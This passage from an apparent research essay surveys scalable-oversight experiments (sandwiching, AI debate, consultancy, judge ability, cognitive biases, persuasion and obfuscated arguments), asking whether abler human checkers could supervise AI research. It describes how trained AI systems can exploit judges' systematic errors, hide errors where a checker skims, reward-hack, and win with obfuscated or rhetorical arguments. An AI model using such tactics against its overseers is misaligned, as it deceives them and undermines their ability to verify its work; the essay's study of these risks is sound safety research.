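The reviewers in the peer review experiments read the papers without help. A checker of AI-produced research could have help from an AI, either the one whose work she is checking or another that criticises that work. A laboratory needs enhanced checkers less if people of ordinary ability judge well with such help, and more if only very able people can make use of it.

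### Sandwiching

To test whether someone can supervise a model that knows more than she does, researchers need questions that they can answer and she can't. Ajeya Cotra, in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed a type of experiment for this that researchers now call sandwiching:

1. Researchers choose a task, such as giving medical advice, on which a model is potentially better than most people but not as good as experts.
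2. Non-experts try to get the best possible answers from the model, using whatever method of supervision the researchers want to test.
3. Experts, who have taken no part until now, grade the answers.

If the answers are as good as an expert's, the method has made up for what the supervisors didn't know. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must stay out of step 2 entirely, because nobody will be able to fill their role when a system is better than every expert. Another commenter expected a business owner who knows the law to get a much better contract than one who relies on a lawyer, much as knowing how to code helps a software buyer.

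In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple method. They let participants chat with a model while answering exam questions from many subjects and questions about stories they did not have time to read properly. The instructions suggested asking the model for quotations and searching the story to see if they were real, and resetting the model often because it tended to stand by its earlier mistakes. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone.

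This seemed to show that people can pick out the good answers of an unreliable model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of four-choice questions and guesses the others, and so scores 47.5% alone. A model scores 65%, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she uses the model's answer only when she doesn't know the answer herself, she will score 75.5% without evaluating anything the model wrote.

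In line with this, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right, though they may also have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation fits the story questions less well, since people could check the model's claims against the text. But for exam questions, the benefit depends on people knowing things the model does not, and will shrink as models learn more.

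### Two experiments in which people mostly deferred

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

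In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half the participants had also read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading them made no significant difference overall, but it helped on questions where the model was wrong.

The participants also took four short reasoning tests. Accuracy correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms (judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises). It had no significant correlation with the other two tests, one of which was a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Numeracy was no longer a significant predictor in statistical models that accounted for other factors.

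Ability could matter more than these correlations indicate. Four questions are a very rough test of a judge. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run will get two or fewer of the four right about a third of the time. If the judges' long-run accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a correlation of 0.25 between ability and scores on four questions would imply a correlation of about 0.6 between ability and long-run accuracy.

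But the correlations may have little to do with judging arguments. The model was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions, so anyone who always agreed with it scored 75%, more than the average participant. The more numerate participants may have realised that agreeing would usually be right. People who take more care with online tasks would also tend to do better on both the questions and the tests.

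In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The participants read the model's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model. Participants with the list scored 73%, against 74% for those without it. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong.

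Experience in law, medicine or artificial languages made no significant difference, but the researchers recorded it only as a yes or no. Accuracy also varied very little between participants, with a standard deviation of four to six percentage points. Luck alone can produce about six on a test of 48 questions. If nearly everyone follows the model, a judge's expertise or intelligence can have little effect.

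### Debate and consultancy

A second AI system can give the judge reasons to disagree with the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two AI systems receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
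5. Each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge does not have to compare every possible destination, because each debater has an incentive to raise the strongest objections to the other's answer.

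The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a problem about prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about the lower half or the upper half, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether Alice's figures add up and whether that number is prime.

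In the language of complexity theory, let H be a fast procedure that stands in for the judge and accepts or rejects what it reads. Without a debate, an AI system can convince the judge of an answer to a question q if there is some argument x that the judge accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). Problems of this form make up NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check. In a two-step debate, Alice needs an argument x that the judge accepts after every possible reply y from Bob:

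∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

With more rounds, the same judge can settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class includes working out perfect play in many board games, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. They call the result an analogy for real debates, because people do not judge as reliably as an algorithm and AI systems do not play perfectly.

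Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can usually ask it questions. In the standard version, the researchers assign the system the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the system argues for the answer it prefers. Open consultancy is harder for debate to beat, because a judge can do well just by agreeing with a system that is usually right.

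### How able the judge has to be

In the primes example, anyone who can do the arithmetic is a good enough judge, and a professor of mathematics would be no better. Someone who can't tell whether a number is prime would have to guess. Arguments about whether an AI system is safe rarely come down to a point this simple, so they may require a much more able judge.

Let q be the probability that the judge sides with the debater who has the right answer. If a laboratory trains the debaters on the judge's verdicts, they learn to do whatever wins. Debate then favours the truth only if the judge is able enough to bring q above 50%, because below that threshold the judge rewards dishonest arguments more often than honest ones. The difference between a q of 45% and one of 55% is therefore important in training, though it matters little for a single verdict.

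If such a threshold exists, enhancement could matter a great deal for a judge just below it and much less for one far above or far below. Majority votes would magnify the effect, because they make independent judges more reliable only when each is above the threshold. If 101 independent judges are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time.

The threshold should be higher for harder subjects and for debaters who are better at defending falsehoods, and it may be beyond any human judge when even the honest debater cannot find the flaw in an argument. If Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie, the threshold should usually be low. To find it, researchers would have to compare judges of different ability on the same debates.

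### Debates about short stories

The early experiments mostly tested whether debate helps judges at all. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published two studies in which people answered difficult questions about stories they had little time to read. Some of them also saw arguments that other people had written for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy, even with a second round in which each side responded to the other.

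*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with questions from the same collection. The debaters were again people, and they could quote from the story, but the judges could not read it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives three likely reasons for the difference from the earlier studies: the judges decided when a debate should end, could question the debaters, and knew much less than the debaters did.

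In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about a story they could not see. They scored 88% after a debate between AIs and 60% without help. Verdicts became more accurate with stronger debaters but less accurate with stronger consultants, because judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, whether the consultants were right or wrong.

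Part of this success may have come from the debaters showing the judges the relevant passages of a story they had not read. Almost any adult can understand such passages once they are found, so these experiments would probably not show a large advantage for more intelligent judges. A checker who relies on thousands of AI-written papers is in a somewhat similar position, because she cannot read them all. But when she has read a single difficult argument in full, finding the relevant passage is not the problem.

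*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. All the judges were AI models. Debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer the question directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

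### Judges with mistaken beliefs

More recent studies have tested debate on people who already have an opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges assessed factual claims about the disease after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it from 61% to 60%. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only about half the time. The researchers recorded how familiar the judges were with AI, but selected them by belief, not by ability.

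*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment with human judges so far. The 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. One topic was supersonic aircraft, which some participants believed had never existed. The researchers chose participants so that about half held a false general belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

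Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had 92 judges and the consultancy group had 80, and each judge answered one question. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it does not establish that these judges were more than 50% accurate. The two groups also started ten points apart, and the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

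Carro and colleagues recruited only people without expertise in the topic and compared them by what they believed. Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more from it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Low confidence is in any case a poor measure of ability, because an able person who knows nothing about a topic should not be confident.

### Panels of judges

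Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges are better than one. They combined the individual verdicts into 72 group decisions, using different voting rules. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighted voting counts each judge's vote in proportion to her stated confidence, so one judge who is 95% confident outvotes two who are each 40% confident. It was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it.

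Weighting votes by confidence helps only if more confident judges are right more often, which they were here. Of all judges who had read a debate, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. If more intelligent judges know better when they are right, they would improve a panel both by voting correctly more often and by giving their mistakes less weight, but nobody has tested this with debate.

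Discussion did not make human judges more accurate. In groups of two to four people, 63% were right after the debate and 62% after they had talked it over. In panels of AI judges that were all copies of one model, a judge in the minority often gave in to the majority, and did so more often when the minority judge was right than when it was wrong. In panels of different models, minority judges gave in more often when they were wrong. The AI judges had been assigned their beliefs, so these panel results are at most a warning that discussion could mislead human panels too.

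### AI models as stand-ins for weaker and stronger judges

Researchers can easily choose AI judges of different strengths, but they have not done so with human judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model read both and judged the solution.

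The researchers tried five pairs of stronger and weaker models. In three of them, the critic made the judge considerably better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge's false acceptance rate was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what it said. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

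If people behave in the same way, an enhanced checker would gain less from a given critic than an ordinary checker does, because the critic would find fewer errors that she could not find herself. She could still reach better verdicts overall. The result also suggests that a judge needs the habit of checking claims, not just the ability, and higher intelligence does not guarantee that habit. In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, twenty minutes of checking still left people more confident in wrong answers.

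Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to testing a threshold. They collected difficult questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to keep defending its answer. In the researchers' alternative, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could change its mind. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, this alternative is at least as accurate as debate when the judge's ability is below some level.

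When the judge varied and the two models stayed the same, the alternative procedure did better than debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, while debate did better by about three points for the stronger ones. But the judge had little to do in the alternative procedure, because the two models nearly always ended in agreement and the judge then nearly always accepted their answer.

In the mathematical model behind this proof, a judge with no ability at all picks the right side half of the time, and no judge does worse. The experiments suggest that judges can. These are the results for two small AI judges after debates between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4:

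| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects) | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.7% | 44.3% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, both judges did worse than a coin toss between the two answers. With another pair of debaters, they scored 33% and 41%. In some of these errors, the judge may have chosen an answer that neither debater had defended. But when the judges read separate arguments from the two models instead of a debate, they were right more than half the time on the same questions. One would expect this from judges below the threshold, although each set had only about 80 to 90 questions.

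However, a weak AI model is a poor stand-in for a less intelligent person. A larger model usually both knows more and reasons better than a smaller one, so comparing them mixes expertise with intelligence. Debate may also affect AI and human judges differently. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both about 85% accurate before the debates. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was at 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 79%, though Claude's drop was not quite statistically significant. A much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%, while human judges improved.

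An AI judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Rahman and colleagues raised the accuracy of AI judges from 70% to 79% by having them play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, which did not make the underlying model more capable. Nobody knows how many IQ points, if any, would correspond to the difference between two AI models. Experiments with AI judges can therefore show that a threshold is possible, but not where it would be for people.

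### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied intelligence among human judges:

| Study | Judges | Was the judges' intelligence or expertise measured or varied? |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | People | No intelligence test; the time limit kept people from knowing the stories well |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | People | Measured reasoning with four short tests; chose subjects few people know |
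| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | People | Recorded experience in the subject; no intelligence test |
| Parrish and colleagues | People | Neither; restricted reading time |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Neither; hid the story from the judges |
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI models | Neither for the human judges; hid the story |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI models | Varied the strength of the model |
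| Rahman and colleagues | People and AI models | Recorded familiarity with AI; varied belief, not ability |
| Carro and colleagues | People and AI models | Recruited people without expertise and varied their beliefs; used AI models of different strength |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI models | Varied the strength of the model |
| Jiang and colleagues | AI models | Varied the strength of the model |

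An experiment that varied the judges' intelligence would recruit people with IQs from about 100 to 145 and give them all a full intelligence test. People with high scores usually know more, so the researchers would teach everyone a subject that nobody knows yet, such as an invented programming language. They could vary expertise separately by giving half of the judges, chosen at random, several times as much teaching. Everyone would then judge the same AI-written reports, some of them alone and some after a debate. Half of the reports would be unsound, so that judges couldn't do well by always agreeing with the AI system.

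The researchers would examine how the false acceptance rate changes with IQ, and whether debate helps able judges more than others. They could also repeat the debates with stronger debaters and harder reports until some judges were right less than half the time. If judges with lower IQs fell below 50% while those with higher IQs stayed above it, that would be direct evidence of a threshold that depends on intelligence. If all the judges fell below 50% together, intelligence within this range would matter much less.

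Suppose each SD of IQ adds three percentage points to a judge's accuracy, and other differences between judges have an SD of eight points. If every judge read 40 reports, an experiment would need about 110 judges for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If each judge read only one, as in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it would need about 2,100. We would learn little about people with IQs far above 145, because hardly any of the judges would be in that range. The 40-report experiment would be about as large as the second study by Recchia and colleagues, which had 106 participants who answered 48 questions each. An intelligence test would have added perhaps an hour to the roughly 16 hours that each participant spent on research.

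## Whether abler judges are harder to mislead

In the experiments with human judges, the AI debaters had not been trained on those judges' verdicts. A laboratory that rewards an AI system for research its checkers approve is training the system on the checkers' verdicts. An enhanced checker may be harder to persuade of something false, or she may just be better at finding reasons for what she already believes.

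### Honest mistakes and learned ones

Suppose a bug in an AI system's code lets some test questions into the training data, and the system reports an improvement that isn't real. This mistake is honest and has nothing to do with the checker's habits, so she has about her usual chance of catching it.

Training an AI system on a checker's verdicts leaves the kind of mistake she tends to miss. If she always skims the discussion of alternative explanations, errors will collect there, whether or not the system aims to deceive her. A scheming system could put errors there on purpose, and could do so in its first report if it knew enough about her.

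When a system is trained on a checker's ratings, her random errors mostly average out, but her systematic errors remain. Suppose she rates 10,000 reports from 1 to 10. Half are long and half are short, and they are equally good on average. Each rating contains a random error of about two points, and she also gives long reports 0.3 points too much, which she would never notice in a single rating. Over 10,000 ratings the random errors nearly cancel, typically shifting the difference between the two halves' average ratings by only 0.04 points. The 0.3-point preference for length remains, so the system learns to write longer reports.

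If enhancement only made a checker more consistent, her individual verdicts would improve, but the training would still push the system in the wrong direction. To prevent that, enhancement would have to reduce the errors she makes every time. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute, lists sources of such errors, including people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

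Debate does not remove the problem. In the game about prime numbers, two debaters narrow their disagreement to a single number, which the judge checks. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice says there are 26 because she counts 91, which is 7 × 13. Bob disputes her total, and the judge has to check 91. A judge who errs at random on one number in a hundred will nearly always rule against Alice. A judge who is sure that 91 is prime but right about every other number has the same average error rate, yet he will always rule for her. If the laboratory trains Alice on his verdicts, she will learn to claim that 91 is prime.

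Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this kind of exploitation "judge hacking". As Carro and colleagues summarise it, their theoretical argument is that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries of different people might reduce the danger. Two jurors who know that 91 is not prime would outvote one who doesn't. An abler judge would presumably be wrong about fewer numbers, but Alice needs only one such error. She would have to search longer to find it, which offers some protection if the laboratory limits how long it trains her.

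An experiment with AI judges suggests what happens during such training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model, also called Alice, on the verdicts of another AI model. When nobody opposed Alice, it learned tricks such as stating that the judge was already convinced. In other versions, a second model criticised Alice's answer, and sometimes Alice could reply.

The researchers also weakened the judge. With criticism alone, the weakened judge was much less robust than the normal one. With criticism and a reply, it nearly matched the accuracy the normal judge reached with criticism alone. But both judges' verdicts became less reliable at a similar rate as training went on. If people are similar, an abler judge starts out more reliable but declines just as fast. This is only a hint, though, since the two judges did not see the same number of turns and neither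 was human.

### Changing the rhetoric and keeping the facts

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily people can be swayed when the evidence stays the same. AI models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, with one side accusing the culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by making them longer or more technical in tone, or by adding faulty reasoning. They did this to the right side as often as to the wrong one.

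Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. Changing one side of the debate moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Separate estimates for the four kinds of change ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

A shift of this size matters most when judges side with the honest debater about half the time. If a judge does so 55% of the time when both debaters argue plainly, that falls to about 46% when only the dishonest debater uses the rhetoric, and training on the verdicts then rewards dishonesty. The effects may cancel out if both use it, but Liu and colleagues altered only one side at a time, so they could not test this. The dishonest debater may still benefit more, since someone defending a falsehood has more use for faulty reasoning.

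Even apart from the rhetoric, the judges did little better than guessing overall. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They had about fifteen minutes and a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, so a professional checker would presumably try harder.

The 88 judges who could say afterwards which side had been altered chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them. But Liu and colleagues asked about it only after the verdict, and judges who had already decided that one side was wrong may have been more inclined to call it the manipulative one. Only 33 judges identified the type of manipulation, too few to show a reliable difference.

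Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but the reason is similarly uncertain. Attending to physical evidence may help, or people who had spotted the decisive clue may naturally have mentioned it.

The experiment may also overstate how much ordinary rhetoric matters, because the researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But they wrote the instructions for the rhetoric by hand, and a system trained on thousands of verdicts could find more effective tactics.

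When people debated each other, rhetoric was a minor cause of judges' mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* classified the debates after which judges gave the wrong verdict. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after one round. Only 8% involved a judge swayed by rhetoric or style. An abler judge would probably miss fewer clear arguments, so this is mildly encouraging for enhancement. But nobody had trained those debaters on the verdicts either, and such training would reward them for swaying judges with rhetoric, which was rare in these debates.

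### Persuasion by volume

AI systems already persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

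The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they said more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. The number of factual claims in a conversation, roughly 37 for an unrestricted AI system and 12 for a restricted one, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had made things up.

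The study did not test checking, because the participants were forming opinions on questions without a right answer, no opponent pointed out the false claims, and nobody paid them to be accurate. But a long safety case also contains far more claims than its reader can verify, and a checker who is impressed by the number of claims will make the same mistake.

A more intelligent checker could probably verify more of the claims in the same time. Knowledge seems to help slightly, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. But a laboratory could also limit the number of claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that this works.

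Waiting may help too. After five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. However, people may have forgotten what they had heard, and forgetting wouldn't help a checker who has to decide with the report in front of her.

### Whether intelligence protects against bias

Bias and the inability to follow an argument are different weaknesses. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists them separately among five bottlenecks in human supervision. A judge could therefore become better at following arguments without becoming less biased.

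Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, described classic errors of judgement to participants and asked how prone they and other people were to each. More intelligent participants had a blind spot as large as everyone else's, if anything slightly larger. Part of their confidence may be justified, because more intelligent people do make some of these errors less often. But participants without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, so knowing that one is biased evidently isn't enough to prevent them.

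Myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports one's own side, is more of a worry for a checker. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told some American students about a German car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles, and 78% wanted to ban it from American roads. They told others that the dangerous car was American and asked whether Germany should ban it, and 51% said yes. The difference was about as large among students with high test scores as among those with low ones.

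In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed many experiments of this sort and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. A checker with this bias might accept a weak argument that a model is safe but reject an equally weak argument that it is dangerous.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic showed 1,111 Americans a table of results from a fictitious trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream looks effective because more patients recovered with it than without it, but 75% of its users recovered, compared with 84% of the others. More numerate participants were more likely to see this. When the same figures were about gun control and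 crime, they did better than less numerate participants mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most.

That result has not held up well. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not clearly reproduce the pattern, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. If the result were solid, it would be bad news for enhanced checkers, because it implies that ability makes people better at reaching the conclusion they want.

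Some of what such studies find may also reflect sound reasoning rather than bias. Someone with good grounds for a belief ought to look harder at a table that contradicts it, and numerate people are better at scrutinizing tables. Overall, this research suggests that intelligence does little to reduce one-sided reasoning, but gives no firm reason to think that intelligence makes it worse.

### Biases that do shrink with ability

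Other errors are less common among more intelligent people. For example, people often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. One such argument is "All living things need water, roses need water, therefore roses are living things." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that a steam engine is alive because it needs water. Stanovich and West found in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008) that students with higher test scores made this error less, although many other biases were unrelated to their scores.

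Able people are also less impressed by empty language. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate the profundity of sentences that a computer had assembled at random from vague, impressive words. People with higher verbal and reasoning ability gave them lower ratings. In *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand showed 3,446 people true and false news headlines. Those who did well on problems with a tempting wrong answer were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. This is some evidence against the idea that people use their intelligence mainly to defend their side.

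These errors resemble some of the manipulations that Liu and colleagues tried. An enhanced checker would probably fall for fewer fallacies, mistake technical language for substance less often, and make fewer statistical errors.

But a computer that strings words together at random does not adapt to the person judging its output. An enhanced checker's resistance to a fixed set of tricks is therefore a poor guide to her resistance to a system that learns from her verdicts. If intelligence removes most of her logical errors but not her preference for welcome conclusions, the system will write well-reasoned papers with conclusions she likes. Some of these papers may be right, and she will still have forced the system to argue better.

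### People beyond Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat smarter than Einstein might notice their own rationalising and correct it. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they blame scientists' attachment to pet theories on a lack of savvy, care and self-awareness, not on a law of nature. This is plausible, but only savvy sounds much like what an IQ test measures, so someone bred or edited for a higher score might not be any more careful.

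The studies of myside bias mostly used university students, who differ less in ability than people in general. Such range restriction can hide a relation, but it cannot shrink a large correlation to nearly zero. Suppose a study finds a correlation of −0.05 between ability and bias among students who vary half as much in ability as the population. In the whole population, the correlation would be about −0.10. If the trend continued in a straight line, someone four SDs above average in ability would be 0.4 SDs less biased than average, or less biased than about two people in three. She still could not be relied on to always notice her own rationalising.

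The trend may change at higher levels of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect a threshold beyond which people understand their own minds well enough to correct them. None of the studies included anyone more intelligent than Einstein, so they can't rule this out, but they don't support it either. In the range psychologists have observed, more intelligent people reason better when they try to get something right, but are about as likely as anyone else to miss that they are arguing for what they want to believe.

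Two historical cases involve people of exceptional ability. Isaac Newton was an alchemist who wrote about a million words on the subject over several decades. The lack of modern chemistry partly excuses him, and he never announced that he had made gold. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, is a clearer case because he kept recommending large doses of vitamin C against cancer after controlled trials had found no benefit. Other brilliant people did change their minds, so these cases show only that very able people can still be misled.

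Training can also reduce bias. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people play a computer game that gave them feedback on their biases, including the bias blind spot and confirmation bias. Two to three months later, the players still made roughly a quarter fewer biased judgements than before the game. Nobody knows whether this would carry over to judging alignment research, or whether enhanced people would benefit more from such training. They might well learn faster, provided someone could tell them when they had been wrong.

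## Obfuscated arguments, and whether a smarter judge could overcome them

A debate can end with the wrong verdict even if the judge is unbiased and attentive. The losing debater may be right that the argument is flawed, but if neither debater can say which step is wrong, the judge has no specific step to check.

### Splitting a claim until someone can check it

In recursive debate, one AI system splits its claim into subclaims that together imply it. The other system disputes one of the subclaims, and the first splits that one in turn. They continue until the disputed subclaim is simple enough for the judge to check. The debate about the number of primes below a million worked this way.

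*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large change to a program. Alice, who wrote the change, defends it. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. Bob disputes a single step, in which the function relies on a library (code that other people wrote). Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to find out which version is in use, without having to understand the whole change.

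If every claim splits into ten subclaims, six rounds are enough to get from a million-step argument to a single step. But Bob has to know in every round which subclaim is false.

### A number that nobody can factor

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater can often exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard subclaims. Its simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes.

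A computer can establish within a second that RSA-2048 is not prime, without finding its factors. The simplest such test relies on the fact that dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1 whenever p is a prime greater than 2. For 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 is not prime, though the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. In practice, computers use the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable variant.

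Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers from 2 to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these subclaims are true and one is false. Bob knows that one is false, but not which one. If he could always tell, he could narrow the range round by round until he found the factor, and nobody knows how to factor RSA-2048.

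Bob therefore has to guess, and if Alice chooses her ranges well, each round makes it ten times less likely that he is still following the false subclaim. The debate almost certainly ends on a range that contains no factor, so the judge rules for Alice.

Bob can present his own argument that a reliable test shows the number is not prime, along with a proof that the test is reliable. But Alice can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, although she doesn't know where. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains an error but cannot point to it.

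Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. Bob might convince the judge that mistakes in his proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, so Alice's failure to find one would be evidence that the proof is correct. Their experiments, in which people debated physics problems, worried them more. The judges had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so they reasoned fairly well but knew little physics. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and they saw no way to distinguish such an argument from an honest one.

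They also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A
- if A, then F

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To find out which, Bob must determine whether A is true, but Alice has chosen an A for which he cannot do this. She can then split both claims in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

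These experiments show that people can produce such arguments, but not how often trained AI systems would. Elasky and colleagues mention that a proposed safety case based on debate depends on assumptions about obfuscated arguments, but their experiments with AI debaters did not test those assumptions.

### How often spot checks find the flaw

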